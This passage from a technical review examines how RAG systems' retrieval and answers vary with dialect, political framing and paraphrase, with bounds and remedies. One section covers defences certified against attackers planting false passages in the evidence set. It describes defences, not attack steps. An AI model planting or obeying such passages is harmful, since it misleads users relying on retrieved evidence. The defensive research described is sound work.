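| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 (not significant) |
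| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

All six retrievers ranked the right reply lower for AAL in both sets. For scale, MRR would fall by 0.05 if the right reply dropped from first to second place for one question in ten.

The paired set may exaggerate the effect because the program made mistakes that no AAL speaker would make. In one question about sore gums, it turned "my gum" into "for me gum" and changed "I have" to "She have". AAL speakers had checked and approved the program's methods in earlier studies, but nobody repeated those checks on the medical questions. Tang and colleagues accept that the paired gap is probably too large.

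Synthetic dialect doesn't always exaggerate, however. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in coding, logic, mathematics and planning. Their versions lowered the models' scores more than rule-based versions did, even when the rules added as many dialect features as possible. The speakers also changed whole phrases, such as "encode the answer" to "wrap it up". Grammar rules miss these changes. The new words could affect retrieval because they may not match those in the document, but the study didn't test retrieval, so it can't show how large that effect would be.

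The questions in the natural set are real, but the two groups of patients probably asked about different things, since words such as "she", "periods" and "baby" were more common in the AAL questions. The classifier also seems to have labelled some careless or non-native writing as AAL. Before the test, the researchers removed nine entries from the AAL group, including "zzxczxc" and "i wana pregnent", but they kept "bipolar type 2 can be cure?". Some of the remaining AAL questions had as few as 20 characters, while the shortest WME question had 119. A very short question gives a retriever less information, whatever the dialect.

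Both sets show a gap in the same direction despite having different flaws, so dialect probably has some effect. The gap was larger in the natural set for every retriever except BGE-large, but the extra difference could come from the subject, length or spelling of the questions.

### What translation and vocabulary explain

Translation gives the best evidence on the natural questions because it compares two versions of a question that have the same right answer. It closed about half the gap for Llama-Nemotron and BM25, and nearly all of BGE-large's smaller gap. The wording was evidently a problem for these three retrievers, but translation also corrects typing errors, so the gain isn't due to dialect alone.

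The other three retrievers gained nothing. Tang and colleagues conclude that rewriting questions isn't enough and that the solution probably requires changing how retrievers represent text. But if dialect were the main obstacle for these three, a good translation should have helped. The remaining gap may come from things that translation doesn't change, such as a harder subject or missing details. An estimate in the paper's appendix, based on the translation results, supports this explanation. It puts the effect of natural AAL on these retrievers' MRR at no more than about 0.015, far less than their natural gaps of 0.062 to 0.077. The translations could also have lost medical details, which would hide some of the benefit.

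Tang and colleagues also tested whether the gap came from vocabulary alone. They scored each word by how much more often one group used it, then added up the scores for each question. They then used a regression to estimate the gap that would remain between two versions whose words were equally typical of both groups. In the paired set, the gap fell only slightly, from 0.051 to 0.046 for Llama-Nemotron and from 0.040 to 0.039 for OpenAI's retriever.

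They take this as evidence that the retrievers respond to more than surface vocabulary, but the BM25 result weakens that argument. BM25 uses only words, so its whole gap must come from vocabulary, yet the adjustment left that gap unchanged at 0.024. The adjustment must therefore miss some effects of vocabulary. One likely reason is that a total score ignores which words matter most for finding the answer, such as "renal" in a question about kidneys.

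Tang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise the dialect from the open-weight dense retrievers' vectors. Its F1 score was about 99%, where 100% is perfect. This shows that the vectors contain information about dialect, but the researchers note that it doesn't prove this information causes the gap. The classifier may also have relied partly on the odd mistakes the program made when it rewrote the questions.

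### News that leans the asker's way

The same paper tests whether retrievers return news that matches the asker's politics. The collection held about 17,000 articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources on each story. GPT-5 mini wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning query about the same aspect of a story. On the minimum wage, for example, the left-leaning query was whether a rise would be "a fair way to reduce inequality", and the right-leaning one was whether it would "unfairly distribute job losses".

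The natural set came from two Reddit forums where people ask liberals or conservatives questions. Two language models inferred each writer's politics from the body of the post, and the retrievers received only the title. The resulting set had 1,327 questions by liberals and 1,225 by conservatives.

The researchers subtracted the share of left-leaning articles in the top ten from the share of right-leaning ones. The table shows how much higher this difference was for right-leaning queries.

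| Retriever | Paired queries | Reddit, all ten articles | Reddit, relevant articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.136 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.009 (not significant) | 0.195 |

Every retriever favoured the asker's side, but the shift was small. Replacing one left-leaning article in a top ten with a right-leaning one changes the value by 0.2, so the paired results amount to one such replacement in every four to nine pairs of queries. The last column shows larger shifts mainly because it covers few articles. Only 40% of the Reddit searches found any relevant articles, typically two, so replacing one changes the value by 1.

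A good search engine should produce some of this shift. A question about inequality and one about job losses are not paraphrases, even if both concern the minimum wage, and different articles may answer them best. For two of the retrievers, BGE-large and Qwen3, the Reddit gap was no longer significant after the adjustment for vocabulary, so it may come from the words and topics that each side chose.

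In the political test, the two askers get different articles, but both sets may be relevant and accurate, whereas the medical test shows worse evidence. Tang and colleagues are concerned that people may mostly see articles that support what they already believe. They didn't test whether a language model given these articles would write a more partisan answer.

### Queries that name a group

Dialect and political framing are indirect signals of who is asking. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) used explicit signals in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They took 100 short texts and made 21 versions of each by adding terms for race, gender, sexual orientation or age. For each version, a small dense retriever then found four passages in a collection of about 140,000 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

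In 599 of the 2,100 comparisons (28.52%), the added term changed how many of the four comments were toxic. Terms for race caused 47% of these changes. The search was exact, so random variation can't explain the result.

The test shows that naming a group changes the evidence, but not that it makes the evidence worse. The 28.52% includes decreases in toxic comments as well as increases. The study also didn't test neutral additions such as "tall" or "from Ohio", which would move the query's vector too and might change the count nearly as often. Many comments on such a site discuss race or sexuality, so a query that names a racial group or a sexual orientation will retrieve comments about it.

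The researchers then asked three small language models to classify the texts as positive, negative or neutral, using the retrieved comments. The added term changed the classification in 18% of cases for Mistral-7B, 30% for Llama-3.2-3B and 33% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B. A demographic term shouldn't normally affect this task, so these changes are harder to justify than the changes in retrieval. Oliveira and colleagues believe retrieval was the main cause, but they didn't run the models without retrieval, and the terms may have affected the models directly.

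### Dialect in the documents

The mismatch can also come from the documents, because some knowledge about local people, places and traditions exists only in texts written in dialect. *Cross-Dialect Information Retrieval* (Litschko, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) introduces WikiDIR, a collection built from Wikipedia articles in seven German dialects and regional languages. Its queries are in standard German, so it tests how well people who write standard German can find texts in dialect, not how well retrieval serves dialect speakers.

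Dialects have no fixed spelling. Munich is "München" in standard German, but a Bavarian article may call it "Minga", "Minkn" or "Münch'n". BM25 treats these as unrelated words. It still averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.737, because many titles are the same or similar in dialect and standard German. ColBERT trained on the collection did better, at 0.785.

The researchers also made a harder test from articles with known spelling variants. BM25 scored 0.390 when only documents with the title's own spelling counted as relevant and 0.353 when documents with other spellings counted too. ColBERT's score fell less, from 0.428 to 0.411. Within a single dialect group, BM25 scored 0.831 on articles in Swabian but 0.538 on those in Central Alemannic.

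Translating the documents into standard German with a small Llama model raised nDCG@10 by 0.15 to 0.29, with the largest gain for BM25. Translation helped much more here than it did for the AAL questions, but the test favours it. A document counted as relevant if it contained the exact title, so a translation that restores the title's standard spelling almost guarantees a match. The Llama model's training data also included Wikipedia.

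For BM25, the mismatch is the same in both directions, so a query with "Minga" won't match a document with "München" either. Dense retrievers may not be symmetrical, because they are usually trained on far more standard German than Bavarian.

### From dialect to the final answer

Most research on dialect and language models leaves out retrieval. Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to testing a RAG system in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, but they gave the model the relevant passage with each question. They asked questions about privacy policies in six varieties of English, five of them generated by rules. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.394 in Standard American English and between 0.301 and 0.344 in the other varieties.

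They then used one model to translate the question and check the answer, and another to answer as an expert on privacy. This narrowed the largest gap between varieties from 0.093 to 0.025. The score for Standard American English also rose, from 0.394 to 0.601, which means much of the improvement was unrelated to dialect. Lin and colleagues had less success with a simpler method, telling models to rephrase a problem in standard English before solving it. Scores improved but stayed below those for the original standard versions.

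Other tests without retrieval also found losses in accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions in several dialects. On one benchmark, accuracy on questions the models had answered correctly in standard English fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when the questions were in Singaporean or African American English. Counting only those questions exaggerates the loss, because it includes lucky guesses that could become wrong but excludes wrong answers that could become right.

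In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested how 34 open-weight models respond to non-native English by translating real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes into their answers, but replies to poorly organised requests with a limited vocabulary had the same weaknesses. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. These effects are small, but a writer who struggles with several aspects could lose more.

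If retrieval also returns worse documents for these users, their total loss could be larger than in any of these tests. Among the studies described here, only the email tests by Chen and colleagues measure how dialect affects both retrieval and the final answer, and most of the loss in those tests came from reading the question rather than finding the email. Retrieval could account for more of the loss in a medical assistant, which searches a much larger collection than an inbox, but none of these studies tested one from the patient's question to the final answer.

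## How far can the inconsistency be bounded?

A hospital that wanted to use an AI medical assistant might ask for average scores and a firm limit on the effect of wording. The limit could be a proof that certain paraphrases can't change the evidence set, or a test result such as 95% confidence that rewording changes fewer than 1% of answers. For dense retrieval, the proof takes a few lines but covers hardly any real paraphrases. Tests can give more useful limits, but only for the kinds of questions and wordings the testers sampled.

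### A guarantee for dense retrieval

Suppose a retriever gives every vector a length of 1, so that a document's score is simply the dot product of its vector and the query's. Let q and q′ be the vectors of two wordings and d the vector of a document. Rewording changes the document's score by

q·d − q′·d = (q − q′)·d

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. Since d has length 1, the score moves by at most the length of q − q′, which is the distance δ between the two queries. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) uses this argument to bound how far a retrieval margin can move when the query vector does.

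In the worst case, the document ranked k loses δ and the document ranked k + 1 gains δ, which narrows the gap between them by 2δ. The gap between any other document in the evidence set and one outside it also narrows by at most 2δ. So if the gap at the cut-off is greater than 2δ, the evidence set stays the same, although the order within it may change.

*Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) proves a more general rule, in which each document has its own limit on how far its score can move. The gap must then exceed the sum of the largest limit inside the top k and the largest limit outside it. The theorem concerns score changes caused by compressing documents, but the reasoning applies to score changes from any cause.

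The distance between the two queries is δ = √(2(1 − c)), where c is their cosine. A cosine of 0.95 gives a δ of 0.316, so the gap at the cut-off would have to exceed 0.632 to guarantee the same retrieved set. For a gap of 0.01 to be enough, δ must be below 0.005, which requires a cosine above 0.9999875, or an angle of less than 0.3 degrees between the two vectors.

Real paraphrases are much further apart. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (2025), which tests systems that turn questions into database queries, reports a median cosine of 0.83 between original and reworded questions, with the middle half between 0.77 and 0.86. At 0.83, the guarantee would require a gap of more than 1.17. Other encoders would give different cosines, but the guarantee would be useful only if an encoder placed almost all paraphrases at nearly the same point.

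### A tighter version

The 2δ rule covers the worst case, in which one document's score falls by δ while the other's rises by δ, but the scores of similar documents tend to move together. For documents a and b, rewording the query changes the difference between their scores by (q − q′)·(a − b), which is at most δ times the distance between a and b. That distance is never more than 2, so this bound is at least as tight as 2δ.

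| Cosine between the two documents | Gap needed if the queries have a cosine of 0.95 | Query cosine needed to protect a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Any (the 2δ rule) | 0.632 | 0.9999875 |
| 0.90 | 0.141 | 0.99975 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.9975 |

A paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original query falls well short of meeting the condition, even for two nearly identical documents. To guarantee that the whole evidence set stays the same, the condition must also hold for every pair of documents with one inside the set and one outside it.

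The bound is so loose because it assumes the worst case, in which rewording moves the query straight from one document towards the other. In a space of 768 dimensions, a move in a random direction would typically shift the difference by only about 1/√768, or 1/28, of the maximum. In the middle row of the table, that is 0.005 instead of 0.141. Paraphrases don't move queries at random, so this estimate can't replace the proof, but it explains how an evidence set can stay the same after a rewording that the proof doesn't cover.

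Adding dimensions doesn't solve the problem, because the gaps between cosines shrink too. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) shows that for random vectors, the spread of the cosines shrinks at about the same rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. That analysis uses synthetic data, and trained encoders may keep larger gaps.

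BM25 has a similar bound that is no more useful. A word can contribute at most its IDF to a passage's score, so in the earlier invented example, replacing "nausea" with "queasy" can lower one passage's score by up to 6.21 and raise another's by up to 9.21. The gap between the two scores would have to exceed 15.42 to guarantee that the passages stay in the same order, but no passage can score more than 11.50 for the original two words.

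A developer who already has both wordings can run both searches and see whether the documents change. A proven bound would be valuable for wordings that nobody has tried yet, but it requires a limit on how far the encoder can move a query's vector when the text changes. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) shows the form such a result could take. If the vectors of two queries are never further apart than L times the distance between the queries, and every document's score is at least m away from the threshold that separates relevant from irrelevant, then any rewording closer than m/L leaves retrieval perfect. To apply this, someone would have to define the distance between "nausea" and "queasy" and then prove a small enough L for a large neural network. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, argue that proofs based on a network's internals don't scale to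 modern language models and lose too much precision, and that statistical testing gives the strongest guarantees currently available.

### From evidence to answers

Since different documents often support the same answer, a limit on changed answers can be much lower than a limit on changed evidence. Take a generator that always gives the same output for the same input, and two wordings, A and B, that each retrieve their own documents. Now imagine an extra run that combines wording B with the documents for wording A. If its answer matches both of the others, those two must match each other. So for the two users to get different answers, at least one of the two steps must change the answer:

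P(answers differ) ≤ P(wording alone changes the answer) + P(changed evidence changes the answer)

The probability that wording alone changes the answer comes from runs with fixed documents. The probability that retrieval changes it is the chance that the evidence set changes, multiplied by the chance that this changes the answer. With invented rates, suppose that wording alone changes 6% of answers, that the evidence set changes for 60% of pairs, and that 15% of those changes alter the answer. Retrieval then changes 0.60 × 0.15 = 9% of answers, so at most 6% + 9% = 15% of users' answer pairs differ. At least 9% − 6% = 3% must differ, because the two changes can cancel only in pairs where both occur, which is at most 6% of pairs.

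The same reasoning can give a minimum for how often changing the documents changed the answer in a finished experiment. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* compared free retrieval with a fixed set of documents retrieved for the original question. Getting from one paraphrase's free-retrieval answer to another's therefore takes two changes of documents and one change of wording. On TriviaQA, 22.2% of answer pairs disagreed under free retrieval and 11.5% under fixed documents, so changing the documents must have altered at least (22.2 − 11.5)/2, or about 5%, of the answers.

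Both calculations assume that if one answer matches a second and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third. A model judge can break this assumption by marking "born in Austria" as consistent with both "born in Vienna" and "born in Graz", which contradict each other. Neither step then appears to change the answer, even though the two users get different cities. The bound is most reliable for short answers that a program can sort into fixed groups.

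When generation is random, answers can disagree even if wording has no effect. Suppose both wordings produce answer X 80% of the time and answer Y 20% of the time. Two runs then disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The sum above still holds, but each of its two terms now includes 32% from randomness, so it gives a limit of 64%.

A better version compares answer probabilities instead of single answers. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. The chance that two wordings give different answers is at most this distance plus the disagreement between reruns of the first wording. The distance is at most the part caused by wording plus the part caused by evidence. If the first wording gives X 80% of the time and the second gives it 70% of the time, the distance is 10 points. Reruns of the first wording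 disagree 32% of the time, so the limit is 42%. The actual disagreement is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38%.

### What a clean test can establish

The rates in these formulas have to come from tests. Suppose a tester picks 300 information needs at random from a system's users, tries two wordings of each, and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Higher rates would make it even less likely, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

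| Independent needs tested, no disagreement | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same calculation to samples with some disagreements. Three disagreements in 300 raise the upper limit to about 2.6%. The method is often used to give a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% risk of error between the two ends, so no disagreements in 300 gives an upper limit of 1.2%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to harmful output and notes that the lower limit is zero when none is observed.

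For current systems, a run of 300 with no disagreements is unlikely. If the true disagreement rate were 22%, as on TriviaQA, the tester would expect about 66 disagreements and an interval of roughly 17 to 27%. Such an interval is still useful for deciding whether a system is good enough, or whether a new version is better.

The 300 needs must be independent. Ten wordings of one need make 45 pairs, so seven needs would yield 315 comparisons, but these can provide much less information than 300 independent needs. If a need is easy, all of its wordings may agree, and the other 44 pairs add little to the first. In the extreme case where all the pairs for a need agree or disagree together, finding no disagreements across seven needs gives an upper limit of 35%. Jack and colleagues allowed for this in their study of product recommendations by resampling whole groups of related prompts to calculate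 confidence intervals. With only about 20 base requests, their intervals were wide despite some 6,000 runs.

The limit also applies only to the kind of rewording in the sample. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) tested four dense retrievers and found that synonym swaps and inserted irrelevant words reduced their performance more than full paraphrases did, so a low limit for paraphrases would not have held for the other two. Some of the drop from synonym swaps may be appropriate, though, because the synonyms came from WordNet and often change a question's meaning.

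A related method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses paraphrases to build these sets. Its guarantee assumes that paraphrasing a paraphrase produces the same wordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original. The paper acknowledges that its paraphrasing process may violate this assumption, and it analyses what happens when the assumption holds only approximately. A formal question probably leads to more formal paraphrases than a casual one does, so the assumption seems unlikely to hold exactly. The guarantee is also an average over questions, and two wordings of the same question can get different sets that both contain the right answer.

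### Average and worst-case wording

All of these rates are averages over possible wordings. Suppose each question has ten wordings, and a system answers 90% of all the wordings correctly. The share of questions it answers correctly in all ten wordings could be anywhere from 0%, if every question fails in exactly one wording, to 90%, if all the failures fall on the same tenth of the questions. If failures were random, the share would be about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

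Significance tests on average accuracy don't distinguish these cases. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found no significant effect of paraphrasing in some of these tests, even though the models had changed their answers.

Testers can find the worst of ten wordings of a question by trying them all, but an eleventh might be worse. They can at best put an upper limit on how common bad wordings are. If they independently sample 59 of the wordings people use for a question and none fails, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of people's wordings fail. Testing this many wordings is feasible for a few critical questions, such as what to do after an overdose, but not for every question a system might get.

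*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces PromptEval, a method for estimating how a model's accuracy varies across a fixed pool of prompt templates, the instructions around a test question. It runs only some of the combinations of template and question, then uses patterns across both to estimate the missing results. From these, it can also estimate low quantiles of accuracy, such as the level that 95% of the templates exceed. In the paper's tests, PromptEval gave accurate estimates for 100 templates with about as many model runs as testing two of them in full, or roughly 2% of the combinations.

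This works because the same template appears with many questions. Paraphrases lack this structure, since the seventh wording of a question about antibiotics has nothing in common with the seventh wording of one about tax. Testers could create that structure by writing every question in the same set of styles, such as formal, casual and misspelt. PromptEval would then estimate how accuracy varies between styles, but it could still miss individual answers that change. Jack and colleagues also argue that the ways buyers naturally phrase a request far outnumber the prompts in such pools.

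### Certificates for corrupted passages

Security researchers have proved stronger results for a related problem, in which an attacker plants false passages in the evidence set. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the generator answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, using a majority vote for multiple-choice questions. If two of ten passages are malicious and the other eight vote six to two, the attacker can only narrow the vote to six to four, so the answer is safe. In general, the winner's lead among the untouched passages must exceed the number of corrupted ones.

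With one corrupted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could certify a correct answer for up to 71% of multiple-choice questions and up to 38% of questions with short written answers, whatever the attacker wrote. They could certify no answers with five corrupted passages, because those five could tie the vote even if the other five all agreed.

The certificate does not apply to paraphrases because it relies on assumptions that paraphrasing breaks, although a paraphrase also replaces some passages and an innocent replacement is a special case of a malicious one.

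One assumption behind such bounds is that only a few passages change. In the consistency-rewards study, the average overlaps of 27 to 52% mean that at least 1.6 to 2.9 of the five passages differed between two paraphrases, depending on the question set. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tolerates even fewer changes. It turns every possible combination of, say, two passages into a vector and finds the smallest region that contains more than half of these vectors. If most combinations are unchanged, the centre of that region can move only a limited distance. Five passages form ten pairs. Replacing one passage leaves six pairs unchanged, but replacing two leaves only three, which is less than a majority. The method also limits only how far a vector moves, and even a small movement can change the answer.

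The certificate also assumes that the question stays the same. The votes from the eight untouched passages are fixed only because the generator processes each passage with the same question. If the wording changes, any of those votes can change, even if all ten passages stay in place. The certificate could therefore limit at most the evidence term in the answer-level bound, and would not limit the wording term.

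Some certificates also aim to exclude malicious passages rather than to keep answers consistent across paraphrases. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) look for the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. They prove that this group is very likely to exclude every malicious passage if attackers control at most a fifth of the passages, the evidence set is large enough and the model that detects contradictions rarely errs. With perfect detection, the limit rises to just under half. *RAGSentinel* (2026) likewise assumes that most passages are honest. When a user merely rephrases a question, the evidence sets for both wordings may contain no malicious passages, so a guarantee of excluding them doesn't make the two answers agree.

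Reading passages separately also has drawbacks. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) notes that the approach fails when a question needs facts from several documents, and that it takes k times as much computation as ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.16 to 3.65 times, which is smaller because each separate call handles only one passage.

Work on search engines addresses a problem closer to rewording. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (2022) averages a ranker's scores over many random word substitutions and proves limits on an attacker's ability to push a document into the top results by swapping words. A version for queries might certify the evidence set against substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms, but it would not cover a user who restructures the sentence or adds background.

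*JKO-RAG* (2026) combines theory with measurements of actual query changes. Its retrieval method shifted 22 to 38% less than a comparable one when the researchers dropped a small word, added a hedging phrase, or removed capitals and punctuation. These changes are much milder than most paraphrases, and the percentages are measured averages, so they don't bound the effect of an untested wording.

### Testing a deployed system

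For a deployed system, a sampling test is therefore the most practical way to get a limit. The tester first draws information needs at random from real use, grouping repeated requests so that each need counts once, and decides what will count as a different answer. Someone then writes a new wording for each need and checks that it keeps the meaning. With the document collection frozen, the tester makes four runs per need:

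| Run | Wording the generator sees | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Retrieved for the original |
| 2 | Original, repeated | Retrieved again for the original |
| 3 | New | Those from run 1 |
| 4 | New | Retrieved for the new wording |

Comparing runs 1 and 2 gives the rerun baseline, and comparing runs 1 and 4 shows how often two users would get different answers. Comparing runs 1 and 3 isolates the effect of the wording, and comparing runs 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the evidence, though both comparisons include some random variation. Testing 300 needs takes 1,200 runs. Run 3 may not be possible with an agent that chooses its own searches, but the other three still work. If the agent can change a calendar or mailbox, the tester should compare its final state as well as the replies.

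To find the cause of a failure, the tester can also run the generator both with only correct documents and with no documents, as Perçin and colleagues did. They set the temperature to 0, which suits an experiment, but a test of a live product should use the settings its users get.

Typing errors, paraphrases and changes of tone need separate results, since an average could hide a serious weakness in one of them. Li and colleagues tested five kinds of variation and repeated the process with five random seeds, which shows how much the results depend on the particular rewordings. Five repeats on 300 needs still cover only 300 needs, however. Setting a separate limit for each kind of variation also raises the chance that at least one limit is wrong. One simple way to have 95% confidence in all five together is to use 99% for each, which raises the limit from 1% to 1.5% when 300 needs show no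 inconsistency.

The limit also has to allow for mistakes in comparing answers. If a model judge detects only 80% of real disagreements and flags none in 300 pairs, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.25%. People should therefore check a sample of the pairs the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

The tester should try many wordings for each of a smaller set of critical information needs, to look for bad cases that are not visible in the average. The tester should report accuracy next to both sets of results.

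If developers use the failures to improve the system, they need a fresh sample for the next test. A clean result on the same 300 information needs might only mean that they fixed those 300. They also need a new test after changing the model, retriever or document collection, because the old limit applies only to the version tested.

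## What reduces the inconsistency, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce inconsistency by rewriting the query, merging the results of several searches, retraining the retriever or the generator, or comparing several answers before showing one. Most tests of these remedies measured the average quality of the documents or answers, which can improve without making the answers more consistent. Few checked whether two people who word the same question differently get the same answer.

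### Rewriting the query

Suppose a system turns both "why do antibiotics make me queasy" and "antibiotics nausea reason" into the standard query "causes of nausea from antibiotics". The search then returns the same documents to both users. If the generator also receives only the standard query, the two answers can differ only by chance. Spelling correction is a mild form of the same idea and rarely does harm, though it can change "desert recipes" to "dessert recipes" when the user did mean desert.

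The method works only if both wordings produce the same rewrite. The rewriter is usually a language model, so its output can also depend on the wording. If it turns the second query into "antibiotic side effects" instead, the two users still get different documents.

A rewriter that maps more wordings to one query is also more likely to erase a distinction that the user meant. If it shortens "best CRM for a startup" to "best CRM", the founder gets a general list instead of one suited to startups. Rewriters can also change the meaning by accident. *CQC-RAG* (Sun, Liu and Shao, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to rewrite a complicated question while keeping every constraint. The question described the Warsaw Pact as having its headquarters in "the nobilities commonwealth", meaning Poland. Three of the four rewrites described the commonwealth itself as having its headquarters in another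 country. The rewrites for that set of questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the originals, so a check based on vectors would probably miss such errors.

Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, measured the effect of reranking search results by a rewritten question instead of the original. They used 115 support questions at Dell and a search that combined BM25 with dense retrieval. A Llama model rewrote each question once, under three prompts that ranged from cautious to deliberately varied. The researchers merged the results for the original and the rewrite, then used a reranker to sort them by how well they matched one or the other.

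When the reranker used the original question, the right article came first about 30% of the time, the same as without any rewriting. That fell to between 8 and 16% when it used the rewritten question. The right article was in the top ten equally often either way, so reranking with the rewrite only moved it lower in the list.

The test probably exaggerates the harm. The synthetic questions came from the articles that answered them, so the original wording may have matched those articles unusually well. Two of the prompts also encouraged variety rather than a standard form. But even the cautious prompt roughly halved the rate. Cleaner wording doesn't guarantee better documents, just as translating dialect questions didn't help three of the six medical retrievers.

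### Merging several searches

A system can also search with several wordings, including the user's own, and merge the rankings. In the earlier BM25 example, the wording with "queasy" ranked a page about seasickness on ferries above the advice on antibiotics and nausea. Adding the scores from both wordings gives the advice 7.66 + 3.78 = 11.44 and the ferry page 0 + 4.18 = 4.18. The advice now comes first for both users, provided that the system searches with both wordings whichever one the user typed.

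Belkin, Cool and colleagues were among the first to test merging several queries for the same topic on a large collection, in *The Effect of Multiple Query Representations on Information Retrieval System Performance* (1993). Ten experienced searchers wrote Boolean queries, which join words with AND, OR and NOT, producing five for each of ten topics. The researchers sorted these into five groups with one query per topic and merged the groups one at a time. Average precision rose from 27.7% for the first group to 36.2% for all five merged, while the best single group scored 32.8%. A follow-up with 75 searchers, *Combining the evidence of multiple query representations for information retrieval*, also found that merged queries did significantly better than single ones.

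Merging helps because documents that several queries retrieve are more likely to be relevant, as Saracevic and Kantor found in the 1980s. But adding a weak query can make the results worse. The search system's own queries, built automatically from the full topic descriptions, scored 45.2%. When Belkin and colleagues combined these with the searchers' merged queries at equal weight, the result got worse.

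Bailey and colleagues tested the same idea with far more wordings, using the UQV100 queries and the rank-biased centroid. They started with the most popular wording of each need and added less popular ones in turn. The table shows the results for one search system. Rank-biased precision depends mainly on the first few documents, while nDCG here covers a much longer list.

| Wordings merged | nDCG | Rank-biased precision |
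|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.409 | 0.474 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.516 |
| All | 0.554 | 0.526 |
| Best single wording, chosen in hindsight | 0.503 | 0.712 |

Merging every wording raised nDCG by 35% but rank-biased precision by only 11%. The smaller gain is the better guide for RAG, where only the first few documents reach the generator. As the last row shows, the merged ranking beat the best single wording over the long list but fell far short of it at the top, so a user who happens to type an excellent query may get worse evidence after merging. Picking the highest of dozens of scores somewhat overstates how good the best wording is, since some scores are high by luck.

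The gains were not specific to one system. Across five systems, merging all wordings raised the average nDCG from 0.400 to 0.517.

### Making merging affordable

Running dozens of searches for each question takes a lot of computation. *Boosting Search Performance Using Query Variations* (Benham, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2018) points out that BM25 can produce the merged total in a single search, because a BM25 score is a sum over words. In the example above, the engine would search once, counting "antibiotics" twice and "nausea" and "queasy" once each. A dense retriever that uses dot products can also do this, since searching with the sum of the query vectors gives the same scores as searching with each vector and adding the results.

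A few wordings provide most of the benefit. In a test with randomly drawn queries, nDCG@10 rose from 0.182 with one wording to 0.236 with five and 0.254 with ten, but reached only 0.262 with 100. The gains shrink partly because the researchers could draw the same query more than once.

Their fastest method merges rankings in advance. The search engine groups past queries by information need and stores one merged ranking for each group. For a new query, it finds the matching group and either returns the stored ranking or uses it to reorder the new results. Reordering, which moves documents found in both lists to the top, added less than 1% to the average search time, compared with 5.3% for the slowest way of combining the lists.

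Returning the stored ranking gives every query in a group the same documents, but this depends on finding the right group. The table shows nDCG@10 for 500 queries that the researchers kept out of the groups. Without merging, the score was 0.170.

| Queries matched to the wrong group | Stored ranking alone | Reordered results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.263 | 0.243 |
| 5% | 0.249 | 0.240 |
| 20% | 0.209 | 0.212 |

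Reordering gives less consistent results but is less risky. If the engine picks the wrong group, the two lists probably share few documents, so the user's own results change little. But even with perfect matching, reordering made the results noticeably worse for 93 of the 500 queries.

In a separate test, the engine found the right group for 97% of the queries when it had the 100 real groups to choose from, and for 89% after the researchers added 10,000 decoys. But every test query belonged to one of the groups. Stored rankings can't help with a need that nobody has searched for, and building them requires a log of what people have typed.

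### Merging with a modern reranker

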